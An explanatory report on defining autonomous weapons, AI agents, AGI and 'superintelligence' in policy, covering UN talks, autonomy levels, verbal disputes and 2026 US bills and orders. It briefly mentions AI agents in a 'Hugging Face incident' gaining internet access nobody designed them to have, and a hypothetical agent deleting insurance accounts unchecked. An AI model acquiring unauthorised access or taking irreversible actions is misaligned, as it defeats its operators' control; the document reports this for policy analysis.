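The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition of autonomous weapons among the main points of disagreement.

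A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had been negotiating the elements of a possible agreement since 2024, and by December it had a draft. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition is close to the American test, and the agreement on it was provisional.

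The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chairman said that the report's characterisation of the weapons would remain useful for years. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft is therefore a guide to the experts' approach rather than to the exact words they agreed. Britain, which had declined to adopt a definition of its own in 2024, warmly welcomed the report.

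The argument then shifted to the word "control". The report calls for human judgement and control. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that this should not mean constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Russia thought each state should decide what form control takes, and saw no need for new prohibitions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

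In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About a hundred countries had wanted binding rules soon, but opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

Opponents and supporters of a treaty can evidently share a definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaigning organisations, describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. The US directive's definition would cover much the same weapons. Both identify the weapons by the absence of human approval and leave the question of control to the rules. This seems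 sensible, because a government can then admit to owning autonomous weapons without conceding that they are unlawful. But a definition alone does not produce rules, and after more than ten years of talks there are still no binding rules specific to these weapons.

### Autonomy as a design choice

The same questions arise for AI agents, which are programs that use one or more AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. Engineers have long graded how much a machine does without its operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment and to the car industry's levels of automated driving.

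*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. It uses the same example at every level, a request to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. |
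| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan and they split the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice on what to read. The user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take an action that requires consent. |
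| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The model, tools and computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before each action. Autonomy can also be high in a weak agent, such as one that does arithmetic in the background all day without supervision. If they are right, nobody can justify a fully autonomous product by saying that better models are inevitably more autonomous. Other scales link autonomy and capability more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, notes that levels of autonomy correlate with levels of generality in a well-known scale by Morris and colleagues.

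Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Developers would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. A regulator could use something like this because it gives a business a specific claim to prove.

The proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and if it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. But an agent may need help because its developer built it to ask, or because it isn't very good. An incompetent agent that blunders through a company's files without consulting anyone would fail every unassisted round and could be rated as having low autonomy. The evaluator's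 notes on who asked for what might reveal the mistake, but the score still mixes up autonomy and capability, which the framework is meant to separate.

Another difficulty is that a user is defined as "an entity, human or AI" that makes the initial request. A group of agents could therefore consult one another at every step, each with a modest level of autonomy, without any person being involved. This definition may be reasonable for describing how software is put together, but a law meant to keep people in charge would have to specify that the user who approves things is human.

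There is also little difference between levels 4 and 5. Feng and colleagues say that an agent that can earn money with one click of approval carries similar risks to one that can do it with none. They also worry that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. A level describes how a developer designed an agent to behave, but the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained internet access that nobody had designed them to have.

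### How many agents make an AI agentic?

Official definitions of agentic AI differ on how many agents it requires. The EDPS reserves the term for a system that coordinates several agents, and a European Commission report describes "a multi-agent system" whose members each perform part of a task. New Zealand's business ministry requires only one system or program that can perform tasks autonomously for someone by designing its workflow and using available tools. The New South Wales government's definition of an AI agent includes adapting "continuously through learning".

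A single agent with access to a company's email and bank account qualifies under New Zealand's definition, but not under the EDPS's or the Commission's description, because it doesn't work with other agents. The model inside most agents doesn't change during use, so the agent keeps track of earlier work by saving notes and rereading them. Whether it qualifies in New South Wales depends on whether that counts as learning.

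Five models that can only send one another drafts of a poem have a better claim to be agentic under the Brussels definition than the program with the bank account. As Osmond and Jego point out, an AI system's ability to cause harm depends on what it can reach and whether it can keep acting, and has little to do with the number of models.

Singapore's government was more cautious in the framework for agentic AI that it published in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the government's definition of agentic AI as systems that plan across multiple steps "using AI agents", and its admission that there is no consensus on what an agent is. The framework instead lists common features, such as some independent planning and action over several steps. This approach is honest and good enough for guidance, but it would be a poor basis for imposing fines.

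None of these texts is a binding legal definition, so no one has yet avoided a legal duty because the EDPS and New Zealand disagree about which systems are agents. Such differences would matter if lawmakers copied the wording into statutes, as they did with earlier definitions of AI.

Osmond and Jego also reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels. They argue that the real change occurs when someone puts a model in a loop, so that a program carries out the model's output as a command, returns the result to the model and repeats. In their view, a chatbot without such a loop is a different kind of thing, and calling it "less autonomous" hides the engineering decision that matters. The loop does make a large difference. But the five versions of Feng and colleagues' agent leave the user with very different amounts of control, even though all of them can use tools. A regulator therefore has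 reason to ask both whether there is a loop and who can interrupt it.

Osmond and Jego's preferred definition has the same problem. It begins with an "autonomous computational system" that pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context", so it uses the contested word twice without explaining it. They also say that an agent's instructions and permissions strictly limit what it does, except where a developer has failed to secure it, but that exception looks rather large after July 2026.

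### One model, two deployments

An employee at an insurance company opens a chat window and asks the company's language model to "close the accounts of customers who have been inactive for five years." The model writes database commands. The employee reads them, notices that they would also delete the accounts of people with unpaid claims, and discards the commands.

In the other deployment, the company runs the same model in a loop and gives it permission to change the database. The employee types the same sentence and the model produces the same commands, but this time the surrounding program carries them out, sends the model the number of accounts closed, and prompts it for the next step. By lunchtime, the accounts of the customers with unpaid claims have been closed.

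A model-based definition treats the two deployments alike. The G7 countries define "advanced AI" as "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Both the chat window and the loop fall within that definition if the insurer's model is among the most advanced. If the model is two years old, neither does, even though it can also empty the database.

New Zealand's definition is closer to a deployment-based one because it refers to performing tasks with tools, so it would cover the loop but probably not the chat window. That distinction seems right in the insurer's case, where a bad answer led to a bad outcome because the insurer had granted access to the database. It also makes clear that the insurer should have been careful. The model's developer may never have heard of the insurer, and Osmond and Jego argue that the EU AI Act's division between the "provider" of a system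 and its "deployer" works badly when the deployer has assembled the dangerous part.

However, a deployment-based definition gives the developer no duties until someone builds a loop that runs the model's commands and returns the results. A developer could publish a model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks, describe it as a text generator, and leave strangers to write the short program that connects it to the internet. A chat window doesn't guarantee human oversight either. If an employee pastes each of the model's commands into a database without reading it, the system works much like an automated loop.

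The Ministry of Defence's 2024 objection was about the same choice, between defining a system by what it could do and defining it by what its owner lets it do. Neither definition works for every duty. A duty to test a model before release has to cover what the model could do if someone connected it to tools. Duties to limit permissions, keep logs and provide an off-switch only make sense for a particular deployment, and should fall on whoever controls it.

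### The overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has tried to make autonomy one part of a definition instead of the whole. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads AGI as *autonomous* general intelligence and argues that systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the most dangerous. The more of these properties a system has to a high degree, the more duties would apply. Systems with all three would face the strictest rules, including strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. Aguirre would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI.

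A definition that requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together has an advantage over one that requires autonomy alone, because it excludes robot vacuum cleaners and standing orders, which act without approval but are neither general nor intelligent. It also excludes a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which may be superhuman at its task but is narrow and takes no action by itself, and a chatbot that may be general and intelligent but waits for the next question. The definition covers the system that many people fear, one that can pursue almost any task for a long time without help, and it gives companies a reason to build useful products that lack at least one of the three properties.

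The definition also gives developers a reason to make their products appear to lack autonomy, generality or high intelligence. Autonomy is probably the easiest to disclaim. A developer can add an approval button to an agent that would otherwise be at level 5, set the button to appear once a day, and call the product an assistant. Or it can sell the model as a chatbot and let customers or a friendly start-up add the loop that turns it into an agent. It can disclaim generality by dividing the product into narrow legal, coding and purchasing agents, with another program to pass work between them. Intelligence is harder to hide, but any test of "high" intelligence needs a list of tasks and a pass mark, and a developer may be able to keep its product just below that mark. In each case the product would drop into a lighter regulatory tier while doing much the same work for its users.

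A regulator could instead judge a model by what it could do in a good loop with suitable tools, however the developer packages it. Adding an approval button would then no longer keep a system from counting as autonomous. But writing a basic loop is easy, so almost any highly intelligent and general model might count as potentially autonomous, and the definition would in effect test only for intelligence and generality. The chatbot that Aguirre's scheme was supposed to treat more gently would be in the strictest tier.

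A definition could keep autonomy as a separate condition by measuring how long a model can work unattended before it loses track of the task or makes a mistake it cannot correct. Two models that answer questions equally well may differ in this, and an evaluator can test it by supplying the loop and the tools. Adding an approval button would not change the result, but the test would measure a capability, which is not what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. Even with this change, the strictest tier would leave out a narrow system that only attacked computer networks, and the cap on computing power would stop such a system only if it needed a great deal of computing.

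## Do vague terms make people talk past each other?

Two people who argue about AGI may hold different beliefs about AI, or they may hold the same beliefs and use the term differently, which philosophers call a verbal dispute. Since AGI has around twenty definitions, verbal disputes about it ought to be common. Several studies show that wording changes people's answers, sometimes by a lot, but there is much less evidence that wording has caused governments to make mistakes.

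### Banning the word

A well-known example of a verbal dispute comes from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "go round" means, and that the dispute ends once people distinguish two meanings. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

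David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The same sentence can therefore cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another. A dispute is verbal if two people agree about how a squirrel moved and differ only over how to describe it, but not if they disagree about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse. Whether a dispute about AGI is verbal depends on who is arguing and what else they agree on, so nobody can show that the whole debate is verbal.

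Asking people to define their terms doesn't always help, because most of us can't define the words we use. Chalmers suggests a method that needs no definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to find a sentence, in other words, that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if agreeing on it would bring them to agree on the original question.
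3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly real, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

If the new sentence contains another unclear word, they ban that word too and try again. When each party has a definition of "AGI", they can also replace the term with "AGI₁" for one definition and "AGI₂" for the other, then check whether they disagree about either.

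This is a rule of thumb, and Chalmers allows for exceptions. Some words, perhaps including "good", are so basic that people may have no other way to say what they disagree about. "AGI" is not one of them, because people can always describe what they expect a machine to do. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with the existing accounts of what makes a dispute verbal and offers another. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. A wrong diagnosis could therefore do harm, for example by leading a minister to ignore a real warning as a quarrel about words.

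### Two officials

Suppose a finance ministry official says that AGI is decades away, and a security ministry official replies that it is near. Each leaves the meeting thinking that the other has misunderstood the briefings they both read.

At the next meeting the chair bans "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". She also bans "near", which could mean two years or twenty, and asks for dates. The finance official now says that machines will not do most of the country's paid work before 2050. The security official says that by 2028 some company will have a model that can do anything a skilled person can do at a computer. Each accepts the other's prediction. Their dispute was verbal, because they had used one word for two events, the first working model and an economy that runs on such models.

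Suppose the security official adds that the company will use its model for AI research, and that later models will do most of the country's paid work by 2035. The finance official still says 2050, because firms will need years to reorganise and build. Neither prediction contains a banned word, so the officials really disagree about speed. Evidence about how quickly firms adopt new models would help to settle the disagreement.

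The officials could also agree on every date but disagree about danger, and a better definition of AGI would not reduce that disagreement. For example, the security official might think nobody could reliably control thousands of copies of the model, while the finance official might think ordinary computer security would be enough.

Chalmers points out that agreement can also be merely verbal, when people use the same words but mean different things. If both officials had said that AGI was near, they might have signed a memo advising the government to "prepare for AGI". The finance official would then have planned to retrain office workers, and the security official to guard data centres. With no argument to alert them, they might not have noticed the misunderstanding until they submitted their budgets.

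People at anti-AI protests may be talking past each other. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe protest posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. The protesters all oppose "AI", but a law on data centres' water use would not address the concerns of someone who came to protest about robots. They may already know that their concerns differ and march together anyway.

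### Researchers' definitions and policymakers' definitions

If researchers and policymakers mean different things by a word, they are likely to misunderstand each other. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, examined whether the two groups define "AI" differently. They sorted definitions into those that compare machines with people and those that describe a system reaching its goals or reasoning correctly, whether or not it does so as a person would. They surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019 and compared the answers with forty policy and ethics documents from governments, companies and campaigning organisations.

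In a survey of 98 researchers, 18 wrote their own definition of AI, and 72 per cent of these definitions emphasised goals or correct reasoning. A second survey gave 86 researchers four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent preferred one of that type. By contrast, 57 per cent of the definitions in policy documents emphasised comparison with people. Fifteen of the forty documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

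Krafft and colleagues found the difference on every measure they tried, including a simple count of definitions containing the word "human" (28 per cent of the researchers' and 62 per cent of the documents'). But eighteen definitions is a very small sample, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56 per cent. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a researcher filling in a survey has a different audience from a committee writing for the public.

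Another result from the study suggests that vague words do less harm than one might expect. The researchers who took the larger survey also rated whether six devices used AI, without being given a definition. Most said that Apple's assistant Siri (93 per cent) and automated number-plate readers (80 per cent) did, while only 11 per cent said so of an infrared camera and nobody did of binoculars. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them most, with 60 per cent saying it used AI. People can evidently disagree about the definition of a word and still agree about most cases. Agreeing on cases is easier with products people can look at, though, and there is no agreed example of AGI.

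Officials and researchers may disagree about which tools count as AI. Krafft and colleagues cite their earlier work on surveillance technology in Seattle, which found that government employees did not regard number-plate readers or software that compares faces with police booking photos as AI. If a city told its staff to list all the AI they used, the staff could honestly leave out both, while the researchers advising the city assumed both were on the list.

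Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions based on human likeness may lead regulators to neglect existing machines in favour of future ones. This is plausible, but they did not check whether documents with such definitions paid less attention to existing systems. They recommend a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which Weitzel later criticised for setting no minimum.

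### One system under several names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether the word used for a system changes people's judgement. They gave 622 people a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a factory uses an automated system to decide which machine part Chris should check. In the other, a call centre uses one to judge his performance from recordings of his calls. The story called the system "artificial intelligence" for some participants, and "an algorithm", "a computer program", "a robot", "an automated system" or "a sophisticated statistical model" for others. The rest of the story stayed the same in each version.

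Overall, people thought the decision fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and the "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". But the "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for judging Chris's performance and the least favourable for assigning him work. The names made no significant difference on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

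Langer and colleagues partly repeated an experiment by Lee, who had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a human manager when the task was assigning work. They got the same result when they called the machine a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names people trusted it less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of a word can determine whether a study confirms an earlier one. That seems right, but one of the four names was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something besides the wording must also have differed between the two experiments, if only by chance.

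In a separate experiment, 397 people rated one of ten terms without any description of a system. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and less controllable than "computer program". Some such differences are not misunderstandings, since a robot is easier to picture than a statistical model. But the term had no significant effect on how well people expected the system to perform compared with a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Wording may therefore affect people's attitudes to a system more than their beliefs about what it can do. Langer and colleagues are cautious about the finding on performance, because the comparison with a human may have made people treat every term as "not a human".

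The participants were members of the public, more than three-quarters of them British, and they knew almost nothing about the system except its name. An official with a detailed briefing would probably be less influenced by the name. The results are more relevant to how the public interprets official terms, such as the new name for AI in US government documents in 2026.

People's opinions can also change while the wording stays fixed. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Both groups read the same explanation of AI. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers about the use of AI in various decisions rose from 23 to 30 per cent. People may have pictured a different product in 2023, but agreeing on a definition could not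 have removed that difference.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran six times with the same scenario. Participants advise the US president during an imaginary crisis. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

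The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. A later RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), dates the exercises to 2024 and describes the effect more strongly, saying that recommendations "varied dramatically" with participants' definitions and assumed lead times.

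Of these studies, this one comes closest to real policymaking, but it doesn't show that the definitions *caused* the advice. Participants brought their own definitions, so someone who already feared China's lead may have preferred one that made AGI sound decisive. To separate the two explanations, RAND would have had to assign one definition to some groups and a different one to others. But the exercises had a different purpose, which Rich Girven, who has written about them, describes as "not prediction but preparedness".

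Chalmers's ban would have cleared up only part of the argument. If the chair had replaced "the company has reached AGI" with a list of what the company's model could do, participants would have been judging the same event. But they would still have disagreed about which danger was greater. Some worried mainly about falling behind China and wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Others worried more about threats to humanity and were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

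RAND's own publications define AGI in several ways. A report by RAND Europe (2025) requires AI to match or exceed people at most economically useful *cognitive* work. Sarma and colleagues require it to do most economically valuable work, without restricting this to cognitive work. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, require human-level or superhuman cognition across "a wide variety of tasks". A system that could do nearly all office work but nothing physical would be AGI under RAND Europe's definition, and probably under Mitre and Predd's. Under Sarma and colleagues' definition, it would depend on whether office work makes up most of the economy's valuable work. A minister who asked whether such a system was AGI could therefore get different answers from different RAND reports.

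### The effect of wording on forecasts

Forecasts give a rough estimate, in years, of how much a definition matters. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones, "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date by which respondents gave an even chance of reaching the milestone was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Metaculus, a forecasting website that tracks its users' accuracy, also has two questions about AGI. The dates below come from a copy of its list made in July 2026.

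| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | |
| | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 69 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | |
| | First general AI system | October 2032 | About 4 years |

The 69-year gap is hard to explain. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task, and because jobs consist of tasks, such machines should be able to do every job. They say full automation would take longer because companies must also put the machines to work. But elsewhere they attribute the gap to framing, meaning that people answered differently because of how the question was put. If the survey was only about what machines *could* do, framing is the better explanation, and the two dates are hard to reconcile.

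The report by Sarma and colleagues also shows how easily a definition can change. It describes high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming people at every task, and in another as doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, a much easier standard taken from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom. (The report states that language models drafted most of it and the human researchers revised it.) A planner who applied the date 2047 to the easier standard would expect competent machine accountants and lawyers much later than the survey suggests.

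Even with one definition, different ways of asking the question can change the answer by ten to fifteen years. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by about as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Both surveys asked about the same milestone, so the change probably reflects a change of opinion. But someone who compared the 2022 survey with a differently worded one from 2023 could easily have seen a shift of that size when opinion hadn't changed, or missed one when it had.

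The Metaculus dates are much closer together, but this doesn't prove that its wording matters less. Different people made the forecasts, three years later, when both milestones may have looked closer. Metaculus also has to write criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues think this sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do, and so tends to produce earlier dates. The Metaculus forecast of 2032 and the survey's 2047 therefore predict different events. With clear criteria, forecasters at least know what they are predicting, though people can still deny that the result deserves the name, as some did in 2026 when others called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI.

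A four-year gap still matters to a government. A ministry that starts preparing in 2027 has about a year before the earlier Metaculus date and more than five years before the later one.

### The missing link to policy failure

Wording clearly influences attitudes and forecasts, but hardly any study traces a policy's failure to a misunderstood term in a meeting or draft law. Luccioni and LaCroix nevertheless make the very strong claim that policy intended to govern AI will "systematically (and necessarily) fail" if the term is as loose as they think. They argue that "AI" covers methods, products, infrastructure and imaginary future machines, with no agreed criteria for what counts and perhaps nothing important in common.

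This does not follow, because governments can ban lead paint in toys even though toys have no common technology either and people can disagree about whether a model railway is a toy or a hobby. A law can work if it defines what it covers for its own purposes and most cases are clear. Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger point when they warn that people make claims about "AI" in general that are true only of one kind of system. A rule written for chatbots may be useless for a program that analyzes X-rays.

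Britain's old definition of autonomous weapons put the country out of step in international talks. This is a better candidate for a failure caused by vocabulary, though the Ministry of Defence knew that others used "autonomous" differently and may have understood its critics.

The international talks on those weapons come close to a test of Chalmers's method. After their experts had agreed on a description of the weapons, governments still disagreed about human control and binding rules. Their dispute over the word had partly been about what they wanted to be free to build.

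Chalmers's ban also doesn't help in court. He stresses that words matter in law, because whether an act counts as murder can decide someone's future even when nobody disputes what happened. A shop and a regulator may agree on every fact about an AI agent that issues refunds and still need a judge to decide whether it is "autonomous". The judge can't drop the word from the statute. But the drafters can use the ban, by writing down what they want the law to cover before they choose a name for it.

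### Disagreements about speed and danger

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: an ability first exists, people start to use it widely, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events.

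People who separate these events can still disagree about how much time will pass between them. Electricity took decades to spread, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity will plan for a slow change in employment, and someone who expects it to spread like ChatGPT will want help for workers ready much sooner. These are different predictions, and each can turn out to be wrong.

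Experts also disagree about questions that leave little room for misunderstanding. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or lower. Different definitions can hardly explain this gap, since mathematicians have a list of the problems and a procedure for checking a proof.

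Disagreement about the dangers of AI can persist through long discussion. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) spent months in structured discussion of threats to humanity. At the end, they still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. They had months to find out what the others meant, so differences in vocabulary probably explain little of the remaining disagreement.

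## What did “superintelligence” mean in the bills and orders of 2026?

In September 2026 politicians in Washington and London used "superintelligence" for at least three different things. President Trump made it the US government's name for all AI, including kinds of software that are decades old. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, by which they meant systems that either outperform people at many kinds of thinking or could disempower humanity. The British MP Alex Sobel used the word for AI that could defeat the authorities and endanger national security. None of these uses exactly matches Bostrom's, which was an intellect far beyond people in virtually all domains.

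### A new name for AI

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording, as do statutes, which a president cannot amend by order.

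Section 3 of the order defines "super intelligence" the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" and so influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence under the order, because someone gives it the objective of catching junk mail, and it predicts whether each message is junk and moves the message accordingly.

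The order's opening section, however, implies that super intelligence is something more than AI. It describes the abilities of today's leading systems as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Civil servants have to follow only section 3, so the contradiction may do little harm for now. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies that the order changes no statute, places no duties on them and carries no penalty. The firm also notes that on 8 October Trump called anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY".

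The contradiction could matter more if Congress acts on it. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". He has to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and suggest amendments to other statutes that use the old term. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and it is unclear whether Kratsios has sent it. His definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, but that section is too broad to help a drafter much. It refers to systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity", a description that also fits things that are not AI, such as musical instruments.

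Suppose Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law. If it defined the new term as only the most advanced systems, a law that made agencies list the AI they use would stop covering an old program that ranks benefit claims, even if nobody had meant to exempt it. If it kept the old definition, the laws would cover the same software as before.

Hindustan Times presents the new name as an attempt to improve AI's image, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of people preferred stricter controls on AI. Experiments by Langer and colleagues suggest that a system's name can change how fair people think it is. But the experiments did not test "super intelligence", and the government's use of that name may not reassure people who worry about powerful machines.

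Giving an established word a new meaning also invites misunderstanding. In his UN speech, Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The next day, Casar warned that superintelligence could kill countless people and complained that Trump "says he wants to encourage it", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Trump probably meant AI in general, while Casar meant AI too powerful for people to control. If both had avoided the word, as Chalmers recommends, Casar could have agreed with Trump that AI in general has benefits, since Casar told reporters he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Their dispute was only partly about the word, because they would still have disagreed about whether to pause the most advanced work.

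Trump signed a second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter list four layers: controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. The commitments are meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so in practice the accord uses "Super Intelligence" much more narrowly than the order does, and its audits are unlikely to reach a maker of spam filters. But the signatories add that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. If a drafter took the term from the accord's title and its definition from the order, the law would cover a large part of the software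 industry.

### The American ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary for the announcement, counted a system as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is based on the system's form and the second on a dangerous capability. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that met either.

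The word "match" makes the first alternative broad. Most researchers would call AI that matches people across many cognitive tasks AGI, so on this wording the sponsors would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. On the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described something more extreme, AI that would surpass human intelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quoted Sanders's own explanation, "an artificial mind smarter than any human". Voters who heard Sanders would have pictured something close to Bostrom's superintelligence, though the summary's wording would have made a company's lawyer worry about products already on sale.

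The sponsors had narrowed their definition by the time they introduced the bill. The table compares the first summary with the sponsors' release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted.

| Element | 3 September | 23 September | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" | Leaves out systems that only equal people |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" | Leaves out systems that are strong in many domains but fewer than half |
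| Modification | Includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify | No mention | Narrower, if the bill also lacks this clause |
| Threat to humanity | "disempowerment" | "destroy or disempower" | Little, since destroying humanity would also disempower it |
| Threat to the government | "overthrowing or undermining" | "overthrowing" | Leaves out systems that could only weaken the government |

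News reports support the first two changes. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first alternative as a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". The Associated Press, which received the bill first, also used "exceeds" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times). The change concerning modification is less certain because a press release can leave out a clause that is still in the bill.

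That clause would prevent developers from avoiding the ban by releasing a system just short of the threshold and letting customers finish the work. But developers would have to guess what other people might do with their models, and how much effort counts as "easily".

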